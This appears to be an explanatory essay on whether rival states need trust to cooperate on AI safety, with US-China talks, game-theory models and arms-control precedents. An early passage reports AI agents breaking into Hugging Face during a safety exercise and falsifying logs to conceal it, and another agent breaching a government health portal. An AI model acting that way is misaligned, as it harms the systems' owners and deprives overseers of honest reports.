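# Trust between rival states and cooperation on AI safety: whether one must precede the other, and whether safety talks can proceed without security talks

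## What do trust, safety talks and security talks mean between rival states?

The United States and China develop the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each treats the other as its chief military and technological rival. Both also face the risk that terrorists will use a model to help make a biological weapon, that criminals will use one to break into a power grid, or that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on computer networks without step-by-step instructions) will act outside its developer's control. Diplomats and scholars disagree about whether rival governments must trust each other before they can cooperate against such threats, and whether the two countries can discuss these risks while leaving military AI for later.

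When a government learns that an AI system built in its country is attacking a rival's computers, it has to decide whether to tell the rival, and the rival has to decide whether to believe it. Similar incidents occurred in 2026, though the victims were a company and an American ally. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cited Reuters reporting that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to conceal their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a harder case, in which agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. LaRoche finds it unclear how either government would assure the other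 that no deliberate attack was under way.

A government that keeps quiet risks its rival tracing the attack and taking the silence as a sign of guilt. If it speaks up, it admits a failure at one of its own companies and may tell the rival which of the rival's networks are open. It is also easy to claim that an attack was an accident, so a government behind a deliberate attack would claim this too. The receiver therefore has to judge the claim by what it believes about the sender, what it can check for itself, and what the sender would lose by lying.

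The United States and China held a round of official AI talks in Switzerland in 2024 and resumed the talks in September 2026 under US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He. At the September talks, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next session, but no public account of that session had appeared by 4 December. According to Bessent, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that included the agreement ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI).

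### Trust, reliance and verification

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, defines trust as a belief that the other side would rather cooperate with you than exploit your cooperation, and mistrust as a belief that it would rather exploit it (as reported in Wheeler 2008). Both are beliefs about the other side's preferences, and a government can hold them more or less firmly. This definition suits governments better than the broader everyday sense of trust, which covers affection, confidence and habit.

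The degree of trust a government needs depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose it gains G if its rival returns its cooperation and loses L if the rival exploits it, both measured against doing nothing. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival being willing to cooperate. Cooperation is worth trying when pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L). If the loss would be three times the gain, the government needs to be more than 75 per cent confident. If the loss would be a quarter of the gain, it needs to be more than 20 per cent confident. Because the gains and losses vary by subject, a government may trust a rival enough to cooperate on one subject even if it distrusts the rival on most others. This calculation is simplified because it ignores the possibility that a rival willing to cooperate may hold back for fear of being exploited itself.

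Trust between states is different from liking between their leaders. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump called Xi "my friend" at their Shenzhen meeting and spoke of a "very special relationship". Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. Warmth between two leaders may make it easier for them to call each other, but it is little evidence of what either government expects the other to do with a powerful chip.

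Reliance means acting as if the other side will do what it promised, and a government can do that without trust in Kydd's sense. It may expect the rival to keep a promise because breaking it would bring punishment, or because the rival has its own reasons to keep it. The government may also have no better option. Wheeler's paper describes a related distinction, drawn by the philosopher Martin Hollis, between predicting that someone will do no harm, as a passenger does with a pilot, and trusting someone to do what is right. For Aaron Hoffman, another scholar Wheeler cites, A trusts B when A predicts that B will at least do no harm where A's interests depend on B.

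Hollis thought that predicting a partner's behaviour was a poor basis for trust, because a partner who cooperates only out of self-interest will cheat once that serves it better, whatever it has promised. Wheeler agrees and makes the same objection to Kydd, whose account also rests on what each side prefers for itself. The objection is strongest where a state could gain a lot by cheating and expects not to be caught, as it might with a secret weapons programme. It is weaker for a warning about a terrorist group that threatens both countries. For AI talks, Kydd's definition is more usable because it allows for degrees of trust and does not require one government to believe the other has a conscience.

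Verification means checking whether another state does what it promised, without relying on its word. Good verification lowers the trust a deal needs because it shortens how long cheating can go unnoticed. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no publicly known verification. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work in practice. For now, each government can only take the other's word or reason that no military leadership wants a machine to start a war on its own.

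People who say that the United States and China do or do not trust each other often mean broad trust, the belief that a rival's overall aims are tolerable. Narrow trust is the belief that the rival will do one particular thing. The United States could expect China to turn any concession on chips to military use and still trust it to warn of a plot to release a pathogen. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, draws on this difference in Hass and Chan, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview with his colleague Ryan Hass. He argues that measures against misuse by terrorists and criminals do not require "broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests".

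### Safety talks and security talks

Safety talks cover AI harms that both states want to prevent. These include accidents, systems that act outside human control, and misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, here mainly by non-state actors such as terrorist or criminal groups. For example, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the Chinese and US governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

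Security talks concern what the states might do to each other, and cover weapons, nuclear forces and military AI. The United States and China already hold some, separately from their AI dialogue. Their militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, the week of the Shenzhen summit, and reviewed how the two sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, as Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports from the Chinese defence ministry. Trade negotiators handle the AI dialogue, which China's commerce ministry placed under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

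The rules for ships and aircraft are a standard example of a confidence-building measure, a small step meant to reduce fear and misreading without limiting arms. They help each navy know what to expect when the two meet. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel covered by VOA that dialogue on AI could serve the same purpose. McGuire also thought that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows.

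Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II means unofficial talks among experts, who may include retired officials and can try out ideas without committing a government. Each informs the other. The Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) interviewed both a person close to the Chinese negotiators and leading Track II participants for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, its preview of the November session.

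The distinction between safety and security is partly a matter of words. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. American officials mix them too. Bessent described the warning system that Washington had proposed as covering incidents that threaten "national security", according to a Ukrainian report, LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Whether the Shenzhen understanding concerns safety or security also depends on who describes it. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent spoke of military decisions, while the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The words that Rediff cites from Xinhua don't mention armed forces.

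### Three cases

Terrorist use of a commercial model is the clearest example of a safety issue. Both countries are possible targets, and Chan suggests that they share limited information about attempted misuse, such as the prompts tried, the model's outputs and the kinds of group involved. But even this issue involves security, because a prompt that got past a model's safeguards is useful both to defenders and to a rival's intelligence service. A complaint about misuse can also become a complaint about the rival. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks and calls the lead of American laboratories the best defence.

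AI in nuclear command, the chain of people and machines through which a state would order a nuclear strike, is a security subject because the weapons exist to threaten the other side. It also raises a safety concern, since a fault in such a system would be an accident that both sides dread. Even so, the United States and China reached an agreement on it in Peru in November 2024. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons; the White House described it more narrowly at the time, as human control over the decision to use them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. A technical desk that handles ordinary AI accidents would then also be passing on highly sensitive military news.

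An autonomous cyberattack of unclear origin could be a safety matter or a security matter. Sisson divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. This division is sound once the facts are known, but in the first hours the victim does not know them. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital, the cause may be a test that went wrong, a criminal group or a foreign military, and the damage looks the same. Chan wants an emergency line partly to help work out who was responsible. If the line were limited to safety matters, the two governments would have to know the cause before they called. The September agreement does not settle which incidents qualify. The sentences from both governments that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces provide for a channel for "incidents" but do not define the term. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted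 in The Straits Times, asks whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

### Four answers

There are four answers to whether cooperation between rival states requires trust. One is that trust must come before cooperation. Xiao (2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes this in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* as the more common view in Chinese diplomacy. Another is that small acts of cooperation build the trust needed for larger ones. Xiao associates this view with Western practice, but Chinese and American speakers both use the argument, and the consultant George Chen said something similar in Shenzhen about starting with farm trade. A third is that cooperation needs shared interests, not trust. Chan makes this kind of case for work against terrorist misuse. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International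 Level Require Trust?* attributes a general version to the Israeli politician Ehud Barak and contrasts it with Kydd's belief that some trust is always necessary. The fourth is that cooperation with this particular rival is unwise because it would use the talks to learn secrets or slow its competitor down. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, a policy analyst in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that formal talks with China on AI governance had almost no support among US policymakers. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Joe Biden, described a similar suspicion in Beijing, telling the same newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

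Official talks resumed four months after Mehta spoke, so outright refusal has lost support in Washington, but the worry behind it remains. Former US officials quoted by Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* favour dialogue because it gives Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good appeal to self-interest for an American audience, but a Chinese official could see it as a reason not to take part.

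Some of the distrust may also be mistaken. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* uses social psychology to argue that states often fail to cooperate even when their preferences are compatible, because policymakers misread an opponent's motives. If that is true of Washington and Beijing, a government that waits for trust could be waiting for a change in its rival that has already happened. But a government can also wrongly believe that its rival is cooperative, and it then suffers the loss L.

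The answers do not divide strictly by country, and one person can hold parts of several. Xiao reports the Chinese preference for trust first. Xiao calls "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic under present conditions but still recommends limited cooperation on technical risks, "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation".

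## Why do some argue that trust must come first?

A state that cooperates with a rival often gives the rival something before it gets anything back. It may reveal a weakness, allow the rival time to catch up, or accept conduct it objects to. A government that expects its rival to misuse these things has reason to hold off until it trusts the rival more. Officials and scholars in both Beijing and Washington make this argument. Those in Beijing mainly worry about what a stronger United States would do with whatever it learned, while those in Washington mainly worry that China would break its promises.

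### The Chinese argument

According to Xiao, Chinese diplomats tend to want trust first because they think formal cooperation on a sensitive technology with a government they deeply distrust will do more harm than good. Western governments, she writes, more often expect rules, institutions and openness to build trust gradually. She gives two reasons for Chinese distrust over AI. Many in China see the American-led framework for AI as an exclusive set of rules and alliances, and they believe Washington uses the language of security to hold back China's development. Chinese officials and analysts give other reasons when they discuss nuclear weapons and military encounters.

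Nuclear diplomacy supports her account. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, reports that Chinese officials want China and the United States to stabilise their political relationship before they take on nuclear issues. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2021 to move towards discussing "strategic stability", but nearly three years later their governments had made little progress, partly because the two sides understood the term differently. Western specialists use it for a situation in which neither side gains from striking first or from racing to build more weapons. Chinese leaders use it for the health of the whole relationship, which to them means above all that Washington accepts the legitimacy of China's political system and respects its "core interests".

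In July 2024 Beijing put off a new round of arms control talks. The foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which he said had undermined mutual trust, and told Washington to "create necessary conditions for dialogue" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*). In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024), Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that a government that looks eager to negotiate invites the other side to demand concessions elsewhere. The suspension alone doesn't show whether Beijing believed talks were pointless without trust, which would fit Xiao's account, or simply wanted concessions in return for them.

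The most developed Chinese argument for putting trust first concerns secrecy. In Beijing Review (2012), a fellow of the China Institute of International Studies argued that openness helps strong states, because displaying their forces deters attackers, but harms weaker ones, because it shows attackers where to aim. If a country with 50 hidden missile launchers reveals ten, it exposes a fifth of its force, while a country with 1,000 that reveals ten exposes a hundredth. The article illustrates the point with a story from a classic Chinese novel, in which a commander saves an empty fortress by leading the enemy to suspect an ambush.

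Chinese diplomats still argue that trust must come first. In its *Statement on Strengthening the Review Process Specific Issues at the 3rd Session* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected to a single reporting template for all nuclear powers, saying it would reinforce the advantages of some and undermine the security of others. The ministry added that China does not have "over 5,000 nuclear weapons to display". The scholar Wu Riqiang traces this attitude to China having been the weaker party in its nuclear relationships since 1964, according to UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney.

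Opponents can reply that a state may share some facts without exposing its forces. The Chinese government accepts part of this. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) presents openness about intentions and policies as the most useful kind of transparency under present conditions. It also lists an agreement under which China and Russia notify each other of missile launches. Such a notice reveals the date and rough direction of a launch, but not where the other missiles are.

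A second reply is that the weaker side grows stronger. According to Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Wu now thinks that China may become more willing to reduce nuclear risks as it grows confident that its arsenal would survive an attack. On this view, the missing condition was military security more than trust. A University of Maryland working paper, *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), instead attributes past progress to moments when Chinese leaders believed that the United States and others were moving towards Chinese ideas about security. It finds no link between that progress and China catching up in some military capability. But the paper predates public knowledge of China's large new missile fields, so its findings do not show whether Wu's forecast is right.

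The argument from weakness also applies only partly to AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had come to the best American ones. A country whose companies publish their models has less to hide about those models than about its missiles. It may still want to hide which of its networks are vulnerable and how many advanced chips it has.

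Another Chinese objection is that rules for managing dangerous encounters can make the rival's presence seem normal. Suppose the two militaries agreed on how an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter should pass each other near China's coast. The agreement would presuppose that the American plane will be there, and the lower risk of a collision would make the flight easier to repeat. According to Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, Washington wants predictable seas and skies for its forces, while Beijing withholds clarity to discourage them from coming.

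Chinese officers have been blunt about this. Defence ministry spokesman Tan Kefei said that Washington should not claim to want a hotline while it "keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific" (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). Two years later, Defence Minister Li Shangfu said that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' territory, adding, "Mind your own business" (PBS, *China defends its actions in warship incident*). After the Chinese balloon crisis in early 2023, unnamed Chinese sources cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* described the American interest in hotlines as a way to normalise increasingly brazen behaviour.

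China's State Council Information Office calls it "hypocritical" to stir up confrontation and then appeal for fewer nuclear risks. According to Rust, Americans think guardrails will improve the relationship, while Chinese officials would rather prevent crises by improving the relationship.

The reply is that a collision would hurt both sides, whoever was to blame for the flight. Crisis Group says the existing arrangements have helped prevent a major incident since 2001, even though the two militaries have applied them imperfectly. Chinese views also differ. Yang Yi, a former head of strategic studies at China's National Defense University, takes the position that Xiao calls Western. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he has argued for resuming high-level military exchanges to "enhance trust".

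The fear of legitimising the rival's conduct matters more for some AI incidents than for others. A warning that terrorists have tried to design a pathogen does not excuse anything the American military does. But a communication line might excuse an American intrusion into a Chinese network if Washington could use it to describe the intrusion as an AI accident.

American controls on chip exports give Chinese officials another reason for distrust. At the July 2024 briefing, Lin Jian accused Washington of "malicious attempts to block and suppress China's semiconductor industry". If a government denies China chips on the grounds that Chinese AI is dangerous, and then proposes talks on the dangers of AI, the talks can look like part of the same policy. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the dialogue as a fellow of the research organisation GovAI, wrote in September 2026 that Beijing may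 see proposals to declare computing power or pause AI training as a covert way to contain China.

The chip controls are weaker evidence of hostility than this reasoning assumes. An American government determined to keep China poor would impose them, but so would one that feared only the Chinese military's use of the chips. Neither motive would make Washington indifferent to a terrorist attack. According to Minh Phương (2026) in *Trung Quốc*, Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that managing shared AI risks would not remove the differences between the two countries, which are still competing for the lead. American officials can therefore deny that the controls contradict the talks, but Chinese officials have less reason to believe them each time Washington announces new controls shortly before a meeting.

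Xiao's paper for Tsinghua University, *Beyond the AI Race*, calls for engagement "even in the absence of trust" and proposes exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises on system failures. In September 2026 she took a slightly more demanding position, writing that real progress in the official talks would probably depend on "a minimum level of mutual confidence". She also asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session. Each side would need to believe only that the other had come to discuss the subject, which is much less than approving of the other's aims.

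Chinese officials speaking about AI in the autumn of 2026 did not name trust as a condition. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to maintain exchanges based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In October, Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said China and the United States had the capability and responsibility to govern AI together, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*.

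The order of events fits what Zhao described in nuclear affairs, so these statements may not be a break with the older doctrine. Trump and Xi first agreed to pursue a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", and on 13 November Wang urged American visitors to turn that consensus into policy, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Chinese officials may think the summits created enough political stability for talks to begin. If so, safety talks require a decent working relationship between the leaders, which a quarrel over Taiwan could end.

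### The American argument

American sceptics base their argument on China's aims. Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, gives the starkest version in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, though he writes about nuclear weapons. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while China and Russia want to replace it. An agreement that effectively limited their military build-ups would frustrate that aim, so he says they will either refuse it or cheat. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when countries need it least. By this reasoning, Washington could easily reach an agreement with Britain or France but does not need one, and it cannot get a good one from the countries it fears.

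Enforcement is another problem, because no court or police force can make a major power keep its word. A country that discovers a breach can only complain, retaliate or withdraw. Trachtenberg adds that this hurts countries that comply more than those that cheat, because the Soviet Union broke treaties while exploiting the American habit of keeping them. The hawks whose views Kimmel summarises point to China's slow and inadequate enforcement of earlier promises on trade and hacking.

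One answer is that rivals with opposed aims can still want to prevent the same event. Whatever China wants for the international order, it has no reason to welcome a pandemic started by terrorists. Another answer is that some agreements need little enforcement because neither side gains by breaking them, though this is true of fewer agreements than it first appears. A government might reliably share warnings about terrorists but hide an accident at one of its own companies, because admitting the accident could do it much more harm.

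According to Kimmel, sceptics also believe that Beijing has an incentive to concede very little and prolong negotiations, because delay preserves a status quo that suits it in some areas. Trachtenberg similarly expects hopes of a nuclear agreement to slow the modernisation of American weapons. Delay is a real danger if Washington holds back new export controls or weapons during talks, but a much smaller one if both sides carry on as before, as they can while exchanging warnings about misuse.

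Beijing fears the opposite, that Washington would use safety rules to preserve the American lead. Both fears can be reasonable because they concern different measures. A cap on what AI systems may do favours whichever country is ahead when the cap takes effect, while a delay in American export controls favours China. Neither fear is a reason to reject a measure that gives neither country an advantage.

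The third complaint is that the two sides may mean different things by the same words. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should be "secure and controllable". An American engineer would take "controllable" to mean that people can correct a system or switch it off. Kimmel warns that terms such as security and controllability can also refer to protecting a country's own technology industry and its national security from foreign threats. A Chinese ministry could then cite a joint commitment to controllable AI as grounds for replacing American software, while the Americans who signed it thought they had agreed that people should be able to switch AI systems off.

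Negotiators can reduce this problem by defining the events that an agreement covers instead of relying on adjectives. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty set a precedent by producing two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms, with China leading the work. But a better glossary would not have ended the quarrel over "strategic stability", which was about what each government wanted from the other.

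Kimmel accepts much of the sceptics' evidence but not their conclusion. The two governments already discuss export controls in economic channels, and Kimmel would leave them there. They will never agree on censorship. That leaves dangers that threaten both countries. To find out which of these a dialogue could handle, Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of Chinese negotiations and six participants in unofficial AI talks to rate twelve topics for value and feasibility. Both groups generally thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The participants in the unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly everything. The sample was very small, with thirteen people recruited mostly through Kimmel's own contacts, but the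 result suggests that people who have negotiated with Chinese officials doubt the feasibility of cooperation more than its value.

Even Trachtenberg favours open and regular communication with rivals, but he warns against turning it into a negotiation that Washington expects to produce results.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

American sceptics have a good test case in the promise that Barack Obama and Xi made during Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2015. Each said that his government would not carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets and confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise did not cover ordinary spying, which neither government meant to give up.

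In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a marked fall in successful intrusions by groups it believed to be based in China. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and it had other causes too. Washington had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. By late 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, and that December the Justice Department charged two men it alleged had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal business secrets. Beijing denied the accusation. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable.

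The wording made a breach very hard to prove. If hackers copied a jet engine design from an American manufacturer, investigators might be able to trace the intrusion to a group and the group to a ministry, but they would still have to show why the ministry wanted the design. The pledge permitted passing it to an air force but forbade passing it to a state-owned aircraft company, and in China the same company may supply both military and civilian customers. The accused government holds the evidence that would settle the matter. As Kimmel notes, neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and they had not agreed on anyone else to do it.

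The sceptics are right to treat this as a warning. China stood to gain a great deal from cheating and could hope to escape detection, and whether an act was permitted depended on its officials' motives. Similar wording in an AI agreement would probably fail in a similar way. If an agreement banned using AI against the other country "with hostile intent", for example, the two governments would also have to argue about intent after every attack.

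The pledge is weaker evidence against cooperation that requires less of governments. A promise to report a defined event within a set number of hours does not require a government to give up a profitable activity, and the other side can sometimes discover independently that the event took place. The early fall in hacking also counts against the view that trust must come first, if criminal charges and the threat of sanctions caused it. In that case, pressure changed Chinese behaviour for a while, with very little trust on either side.

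### Any cooperation, or costly cooperation?

People who say that trust must come first often conflate two claims. One is that rivals need trust to cooperate at all. The other is that they need it for cooperation that is intrusive or requires sacrifice, such as opening laboratories to inspectors, sharing the inner workings of a model or halting a training run.

The first claim fits poorly with China's conduct. In September 2024, two months after Beijing cited damaged trust as its reason for putting off arms control talks, it warned other countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. The Pentagon said it had received advance notice. China gave up little by giving the warning, which lowered the chance that someone would mistake the test for an attack. Xiao's description of the Chinese view is also narrower than the slogan, since it concerns formal cooperation in sensitive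 areas of technology.

The second claim is much stronger, because the possible losses are larger and sometimes permanent. A state that let a rival copy its most capable AI system could not take the system back. The Chinese argument about secrecy and the American argument about cheating both apply fully here.

Yet intrusive cooperation does not always require trust in the rival itself. China had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member, according to China's State Council Information Office. The inspectors work for an international organisation that applies the same treaty to all its members, and they look for weapons that China has renounced, so Chinese officials can accept them without trusting the United States. No international body has a comparable right to inspect AI laboratories, and a leading laboratory's secrets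 are worth far more to a competitor than those of most chemical plants.

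## Can states cooperate without trusting each other?

People cooperate with strangers every day without knowing much about their motives. Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi argue in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) that institutions, professional rules, reputations and supervision make much of this possible, and that modern societies depend less on trust between individuals than people suppose. A patient can let an unfamiliar surgeon operate because the hospital and the licensing board have their own reasons to keep out incompetent surgeons.

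No higher authority vets or disciplines the United States and China, so a government that distrusts its rival has to protect itself. It can punish bad conduct afterward, risk little at the start, or check what the rival does.

### Repeated dealings

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each receives R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the other receives S (the sucker's payoff). Because T > R > P > S, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with P when they could have had R. Two governments considering a joint limit on a dangerous kind of AI might be in this position, with each preferring joint restraint to a race but most preferring to develop the AI while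 the other holds back.

Repetition changes the calculation, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod showed in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Let w be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with the present one. It is below 1, and it falls if the player is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again. Continued cooperation is worth R + wR + w²R + ..., which adds up to R/(1 − w). A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperation pays at least as well when

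w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. A government that values the next round at least half as much as this one has reason to keep cooperating, even if it would cheat in a single encounter. Cooperation requires more patience when the punishment for cheating is milder. Under tit for tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's computer tournaments, each player copies the other's last move, so a cheater can restore cooperation after one bad round. With S = 0, tit for tat needs a w of at least 0.67.

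This is reliance without trust, but each government still has to expect the other to play this way. If both expect defection, both will defect, and neither can do better by changing course alone. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. It's also hard to say what w is for a government. President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and may care less about 2035 than his successors will.

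The argument is much weaker when cheating is hidden. If a cheater collects T for n rounds before the other side notices, the condition becomes wⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the same payoffs, w must be at least 0.84 if discovery takes four rounds and 0.93 if it takes ten. If the other side never notices, the condition cannot be met, however patient the states are.

The possibility of a decisive win is a greater threat to cooperation. At w = 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 30, while ordinary cheating is worth only 14 because the punishment lasts so long. But if one successful act of cheating left the victim unable to retaliate, the cheater would not have to fear punishment, and any prize worth more than 30 would beat cooperation. Some governments and companies think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be such a prize. The model breaks down even if they are wrong,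 because the belief alone is enough to make a government treat the next round as the last one that matters.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how these two problems would affect a pause in AI development. A leading country and a follower six months behind both stop, and either can cheat by advancing in secret. The other country can respond only if it finds out while there is still time to restart. At the beginning of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But computing power keeps doubling every six months, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the agreement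 out from the start.

Gan's numbers come from assumed payoffs and a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not predictions about the United States and China. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Gan also finds that a follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A pause would therefore become harder to police as China's computing power approaches America's, contrary to the common idea that equals find it easiest to make deals.

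Repeated exchanges can sustain cooperation much more easily on routine warnings about misuse than on a pause. The two governments would exchange many warnings, no single warning would decide the contest between their countries, and either government could stop sending them if it kept receiving nothing useful in return. The arrangement is still vulnerable to concealment, because a government might never learn that its rival had withheld a warning.

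### Steps that expose little

Some dealings between rivals are assurance games rather than prisoner's dilemmas. Both governments might prefer a working exchange of warnings about terrorist plots to receiving warnings without giving any, since a plot that the rival fails to stop can also kill their own citizens. In that case R is greater than T, so the order of payoffs is R > T > P > S, and the only reason for either side to hold back is fear that the other will.

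Andrew Kydd's model of trust includes states with these preferences and states that would rather exploit a partner, and neither side knows which kind it faces. A simplified version shows how much confidence a government needs. Let p be the probability that the rival reciprocates. Cooperating is then worth pR + (1 − p)S, and holding back is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperation is at least as good when

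p ≥ (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

This has the same form as L/(G + L), with R − T as the gain and P − S as the loss. If R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the government needs to be 67 per cent confident that its rival will reciprocate. If the step gives little away, so that a government whose rival fails to reciprocate gets 1.8 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 0.2/1.2, or 17 per cent. A government could then be right to take the step even if it thought its rival probably wouldn't reciprocate.

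A rival that wants to cooperate may be too afraid to do so, so p, the chance that it will cooperate, can be lower than the chance that it wants to. A government might be 80 per cent sure that its rival wants to cooperate, but think that a willing rival has only a 70 per cent chance of overcoming its own fears. That makes p 56 per cent, which is too low for the first step but more than enough for the second. Reducing both sides' exposure means the government risks less by cooperating, and it also makes the rival more likely to cooperate by giving it less to fear.

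A smaller step lowers the threshold only if it reduces the possible loss by a larger proportion than the possible gain. If both shrink equally, the threshold stays the same. For example, a loss of 0.2 and a gain of 0.1 again require 67 per cent confidence. Telling a rival that a named group has asked a model for help with a toxin carries a small possible loss compared with the gain. Passing on the exact prompt that defeated the model's safeguards would be more useful but also riskier. If diplomats choose a topic because it is harmless, it may have so little value that neither side puts any effort into it.

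In terms of the formula, the sceptics and the advocates of talks disagree about whether T is greater than R. If it is, a single act of cooperation is never worthwhile, whatever the value of p, because a state gains more by exploiting its rival even when the rival is certain to cooperate. Trachtenberg's argument about China's aims depends on payoffs like these, at least for limits on weapons. Kyle Chan's argument about terrorism depends on R being greater than T. They could both be right, since they are discussing different subjects. Whether a run of successful small steps would justify larger ones is a separate question.

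### Parallel action

If S is at least as large as P, and R is at least as large as T, a state does at least as well by taking a step as by not taking it, whatever its rival does, and the threshold falls to zero. Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, bases a policy on this case in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks from its own systems because its own security requires it, "regardless of what the other does". An American laboratory that checks whether its model can help design a pathogen protects Americans even if no Chinese laboratory does the same.

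In 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), each leader already wanted this for his own country, and neither made it depend on the other doing the same. They negotiated only when and where to announce it.

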